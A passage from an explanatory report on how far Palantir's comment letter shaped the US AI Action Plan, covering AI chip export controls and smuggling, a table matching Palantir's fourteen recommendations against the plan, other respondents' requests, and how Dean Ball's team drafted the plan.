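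Palantir also wanted to hold the next global AI summit in Silicon Valley in 2025, after those in the United Kingdom, South Korea and France. It hoped to remind the technology industry of its Cold War ties to the military. At the Paris summit in February 2025, India had already emerged as the next host, so the proposal came late. India held the summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

### Chip controls since the letter

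The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Palantir wanted strict rules on "high-end AI chips", regular updates to the list of controlled technologies and a common approach with allies. In January 2025 the Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

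Trump then went further and agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the government eased its licensing policy in January 2026 and imposed a 25% tariff on the chips, which had to pass through the United States on their way to China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, pressed staff to approve sales faster. The ban on the newest chips remained, but allowing H200 sales clearly departed from what Palantir had recommended.

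The Chinese government then held back many of the chips. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because the government had not approved large-scale imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200 family to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them, but did not explain why.

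The US tightened its policy again that month, this time on remote access to chips. A Chinese company can rent computing time in a Malaysian data centre and train a model there without any chip entering China. Palantir's letter, which is about physical chips, does not mention this route. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires a licence for chips when the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing capacity. An H200 rates at about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s.

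The rule also formally abolishes most of the Diffusion Rule and requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned customers. The Commerce Department issued it, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it.

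### Smuggling

Palantir was right to treat smuggling through third countries as a serious problem. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long denied that the company's chips were being smuggled. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement. His testimony confirms that smuggling happens but does not establish how many chips have reached China. Huang maintained that Nvidia follows the export rules but cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain.

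Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that US authorities are investigating on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang testified that Nvidia had learned Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at its data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

Palantir proposes software that traces chips and looks for suspicious patterns in global sales. Such a system might compare a buyer's orders with customs records and the size of its data centres, then flag a company that has bought far more chips than it could install. Palantir already does similar work for intelligence agencies, so it could expect to compete for a contract to build the system.

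The Megaspeed case suggests that better detection would solve only part of the problem, because officials must also be willing to act when software warns them about a buyer. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for sales records until May 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid upsetting relations with China.

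Congress is considering a more direct method in the Chip Security Act, introduced two months after Palantir's letter, which would require exported chips to have a mechanism that helps reveal whether someone has diverted them. One option is for the chip to answer a signal from a server at a known location. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia staff had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

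The bill would also accept on-site inspections. These would be "periodic" rather than random, which could give smugglers time to move the evidence, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a post by a blogger who disclaims legal expertise. Lawmakers were still negotiating the text in November as part of the annual defence bill. On the day of the Huang hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, backed a group of chip-control measures for the defence bill, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

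### The case for selling

The main argument against strict controls is that they give Chinese companies a reason to build their own chips, while American companies lose customers and influence. Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). James reported in August that Chinese-made chips had taken over the home market before the first H200s arrived (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

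Supporters of controls reply that China wants its own chip industry whatever the United States does, so selling to it would only give Chinese developers more computing power in the meantime. Events in 2026 support this argument. When Washington allowed H200 sales, Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies needed more computing power. Years of US controls may have convinced Beijing not to rely on American suppliers. If so, the critics were right about the original policy, but that would not make resuming sales an effective way to restore the dependence.

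## How far the plan reflected Palantir and the defence industry

Chip controls are one of two subjects on which the plan most resembles Palantir's letter. Officials could have taken the idea from Palantir, another respondent or existing policy, and comparing the two texts can't show which.

Readers can check whether the plan and Palantir's letter make the same recommendations by comparing the two texts. Showing that officials included something because Palantir had asked for it requires evidence about the drafting, such as an early version, an email or an admission. Without that evidence, one match on a recommendation that few others made, and that the government was not already following, is a better clue to Palantir's influence than many matches on common recommendations.

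### The fourteen recommendations

The table pairs each of Palantir's recommendations with the nearest action in the plan. The plan's text is from *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. A match is "close" if the plan recommends much the same step, and "partial" if the plan shares the aim but covers less or uses a different method.

| Palantir's recommendation | Nearest provision in the plan | Match |
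|---|---|---|
| 1a. Strengthen FASA | A GSA "procurement toolbox" for choosing among AI models, with no preference for commercial products | None |
| 1b. Speed up the ATO | A GSA programme for passing AI tools between agencies, with nothing on security approvals | None |
| 1c. Use more OTs to buy AI | OTs appear only as a way to fund manufacturing technology | None |
| 2a. Testing and evaluation | Guidelines for agencies to run their own evaluations, and regular meetings to share lessons | Close |
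| 2b. Privacy, security and data governance | Secure access to restricted data, and AI that is secure by design | Partial |
| 3a. Testbeds on each agency's data | Testbeds run through the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation | Partial |
| 3b. 1% of every agency's budget | No spending target | None |
| 4a. AI in command systems | Automation of priority Defense Department workflows, and a virtual proving ground | Partial |
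| 4b. Healthcare data | National standards for AI in healthcare, and quality standards for biological data | Partial |
| 4c. Fraud detection | Nothing on fraud against the government | None |
| 4d. Flagship project in nine months | Pilots to improve public services at some agencies, with no deadline | None |
| 5a. Summit in Silicon Valley | No summit | None |
| 5b. Keep advanced chips from China | Location checks on chips, and more monitoring of buyers abroad | Close |
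| 5c. Develop AI with allies | Exports of American AI, and shared export controls | Partial |

The plan nearly matches two of Palantir's 14 recommendations, partly matches five and omits seven. The omitted recommendations include all three procurement proposals, which open the letter and matter most to Palantir's business. The plan's most specific instruction on purchasing is for the government to contract only with developers whose language models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". This adds a condition to commercial sales, and Palantir later opposed the GSA clause that put the policy into contracts.

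The plan gives a central role in testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. CAISI would help write guidelines that let agencies test AI for their own missions, much as Palantir wanted. The plan also proposes lending AI specialists between agencies, but does not include the small, permanent testing teams proposed in Palantir's letter.

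On chips, the plan and Palantir agree mostly about enforcement. Dean Ball, a former OSTP adviser and the plan's main drafter, said in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that the plan calls on the government to enforce chip controls but takes no position on what those controls should be. According to Statecraft, the administration lifted a ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China the same month it published the plan. Officials could therefore support strict enforcement without supporting the strict limits that Palantir also wanted.

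The plan partly matches Palantir's proposal for testbeds. It includes testbeds for trying out AI systems and, separately, secure computing for restricted federal data. Together these might serve the purpose Palantir had in mind, but both belong to the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation, which mainly fund research. An agency with a fraud problem would still need a way to involve its investigators and use its data.

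The military provisions include something like the path from experiment to production that Palantir asked for. Under the plan, once the Defense Department has successfully automated a workflow with AI, it should try to switch to the new method permanently. But the plan doesn't mention command and control systems or Project Maven, and it proposes no extra money for them.

Ball's account explains some of the gaps. He told Statecraft that the drafters looked for steps that agencies could take with their existing legal powers and budgets, which would exclude amending FASA. In *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), a podcast interview, he added that the plan did not explicitly call for moving money around within agency budgets, which leaves little room for a 1% target. His account doesn't explain why the plan left out faster ATOs or better fraud detection, because agencies could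 have started on both without Congress.

Officials may also have left the commercial preference out of the plan because Trump had already ordered agencies in April 2025 to apply it. The administration agreed with Palantir on that point despite the omission.

### What others asked for

Other organisations made many of the same requests as Palantir. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from the submissions of 721 organisations. Its *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) counts 476 on government procurement and 194 on export controls. Recurring requests included faster authorisations to operate (ATOs), standard commercial terms, software to track chips and coordination of export controls with allies. Like Palantir, AI companies that did not develop the most advanced models tended to concentrate on procurement.

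The plan's chip provisions are closer to two other requests on IFP's list, for features that reveal a chip's location and for intelligence agencies to share information with the Commerce Department's export control office. Palantir asked for "enhanced traceability" but did not specifically mention either request.

Palantir's more unusual proposals were the 1% target, the nine-month deadline, the Silicon Valley summit and the review of every project for compliance with FASA. None of them is among IFP's recurring requests or in the plan. If the plan had included one, that would have been the best textual clue that officials had drawn on Palantir's letter.

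The evidence of influence is stronger for some other respondents. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a Harvard working paper on the responses, reports that the venture capital firm True Ventures proposed an "AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center" for cybersecurity threats. The plan recommends creating a body with that name. The General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of another investor, wanted more funding for "AI Centers of Excellence", a phrase that also appears in the plan. These matches don't prove influence, because both phrases could have come from somewhere else.

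Several organisations said the plan reflected their advice. In *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a White House collection of endorsements, Anthropic said that many of the recommendations reflected its response to OSTP. The National Association of Wholesaler-Distributors wrote much the same about its own submission, and the Business Software Alliance said that the plan advanced its recommendations. With so many submissions and policy actions, many respondents could find something they had asked for. In its own statement in the collection, Palantir called the plan "the source code for the next American century" but did not mention its letter.

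### The wider defence industry

The National Defense Industrial Association, which represents more than 1,700 companies, dated its comments one day before Palantir's and made similar procurement requests (NDIA, 2025). It asked for quicker authorizations to operate, more reciprocity between agencies, and greater use of other transaction agreements and standard commercial terms.

NDIA wrote that getting an ATO can take over a year, and that a company needs an agency to sponsor it before the process can begin, even though the company bears almost all the cost. It wanted companies to be able to start the process themselves. The plan includes none of this, although Palantir, NDIA and other respondents all wanted faster approvals.

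The plan came closer to meeting NDIA's requests about computing power. NDIA urged the government to secure enough commercial cloud capacity at every level of classification, and to consider locking in current prices as airlines do with fuel. The plan recommends wider use of classified computing, and agreements that would give the Defense Department priority access to computing in a national emergency. It also proposes a forward market in computing power, where buyers could fix a price in advance, but this is meant to help start-ups and academics.

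Large cloud companies had similar interests. Carvão and colleagues report that Amazon asked for sustained investment in classified computing, and that Microsoft wanted defence and intelligence agencies to adopt American AI models. Palantir rents its computing power, and its letter does not ask for computing capacity. On computing capacity, the plan is closer to the positions of the companies that supply it to the military than to Palantir's.

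NDIA also complained that major open models, which anyone can download, have licences that forbid military use. It wanted the Defense Department to negotiate with developers to remove the restriction. The plan promotes open models but does not address licensing for military use.

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the plan with comments from 755 organisations. (IFP counted fewer because each group sorted the submissions itself.) The plan followed the general trend of the comments on AI education, energy, data centres and cooperation with industry. It went further than the commenters on export controls, chip manufacturing and the Defense Department's role in AI development.

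The IAPP attributes those differences mainly to the administration's own priorities. Officials may instead have given extra weight to a minority who cared most about defence, including Palantir and NDIA. The IAPP doesn't report how many organisations took each position, so its comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Carvão and colleagues counted positions, but their categories make it hard to pick out the defence industry. They read 45 responses closely, including Lockheed Martin's but not Palantir's, and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model to classify the whole set by type of respondent and outlook on AI. They discarded 485 responses as vague or off-topic, which left 16 from "Big Tech", 249 from "Small Tech" and 9,318 from "Civil Society".

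Lockheed Martin was in the Big Tech group. The model's instructions gave Boeing as an example of civil society and put every trade association in that group, which would include NDIA. Palantir fits the paper's definition of Small Tech. The totals for the three groups therefore can't show what defence companies wanted.

Gemini was instructed to apply the paper's "National Security Hawk" label to any comment that stressed American AI leadership in international competition. OSTP had worded its question in a way that let a respondent earn the label just by answering it. In a trial, Gemini and an OpenAI model agreed on about 85% of the outlook labels, but both followed the same kind of instructions. The paper also came out in June 2025, a month before the plan, so it can't show which requests succeeded.

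### How officials wrote the plan

Ball's interviews are the most direct evidence of how officials used the comments. He told Statecraft that by late April he had a draft about 75% similar to the final plan. A letter could therefore have affected the basic design only if it reached the drafters within about six weeks after comments closed. Ball also said he had done most of his research for the plan before he joined the White House.

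Ball found some of the comments extremely useful, such as detailed advice on power for data centres, a subject Palantir did not address. According to Frazier and colleagues, Ball said that officials turned down many great ideas from the public to keep the plan short and focused. He had considered a section on agriculture after reading comments from groups such as dairy farmers, but dropped it because he was not confident enough about what to recommend.

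In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, Ball said he met hundreds of people, possibly more than a thousand, while preparing the plan. A company could have made its case in one of those meetings without its argument appearing in the public comments.

Agencies then spent about two and a half months revising the draft with Ball. He generally sent each agency only the parts that concerned it, partly to prevent leaks and partly because he thought wider review would kill good ideas. When agencies disagreed, he decided what went in. The Defense Department could have used this process to add ideas from its suppliers, including Palantir, but in his interviews Ball does not identify a provision that began that way.

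Ball also shared some of Palantir's views. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the US military was less agile in adopting AI than he would like, and that quick analysis of intelligence could be decisive in war. He called adoption a theme of the entire plan. An official with these opinions could write a plan that resembled Palantir's advice without relying on the company's letter.

Some of the matching provisions continued older policies. A 2018 law already required the regulations on secure access to federal data that the plan calls for, and chip controls on China were already in force.

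### Lobbying and personal ties

Palantir had connections to the administration apart from the letter. In his launch-day post, Ball named three official authors for the plan: OSTP director Michael Kratsios, White House AI adviser David Sacks, and Marco Rubio as national security adviser. Kratsios had worked for Peter Thiel, Palantir's co-founder and chairman. Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, is a former Palantir employee.

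The plan's launch also had a link to Palantir. According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, the hosts were the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, and the Hill and Valley Forum, which brings together technology executives and politicians. Jacob Helberg, who co-founded the forum, had advised Palantir's chief executive.

Such ties can give a company easier access to officials, and people who have worked together may share an outlook. They do not show that anyone inserted a Palantir proposal into the plan. The plan omits Palantir's procurement requests, which would be hard to explain if the company had been able to dictate its contents through these contacts.

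Lobbying records can't settle the matter either, because US disclosure forms list the subjects lobbyists raised and the institutions they contacted, but not what they said or which officials they met. Palantir's disclosure about the N3C health database came five months after the plan.

### Industry and the public

The plan reflected companies' comments as a group more than those from individuals. IFP found that about 93% of the responses came from individuals, and that about 95% of those concerned AI and copyright, often the effect on artists. The plan does not mention copyright. It also leaves out a national privacy law and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI, both of which the IAPP identified as common requests from organisations.

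Before the plan came out, Carvão and colleagues warned the administration against "a singular industry-driven narrative". One group they quote, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wanted the public to be able to comment before agencies bought AI, to help "weed out bogus products". Public comment would add a step to purchases that Palantir wanted to speed up.

Supporters of the plan saw industry's involvement as a strength. In the White House's collection of endorsements, the General Catalyst Institute describes the process as "inclusive" and cites its own submission on behalf of start-ups. NetChoice, a technology trade group, praises the plan for focusing on where the government can help the private sector and otherwise leaving it alone.

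Companies also had an advantage because officials wanted specific actions for agencies. IFP judged more than 90% of the individual submissions to be extremely short and without substantive policy ideas, whereas a company could pay staff to write detailed proposals. But officials can still learn what people want from a short comment. The IAPP reports that Trump addressed the copyright dispute in his speech announcing the plan, arguing that enforcement should not go so far that it held back innovation.
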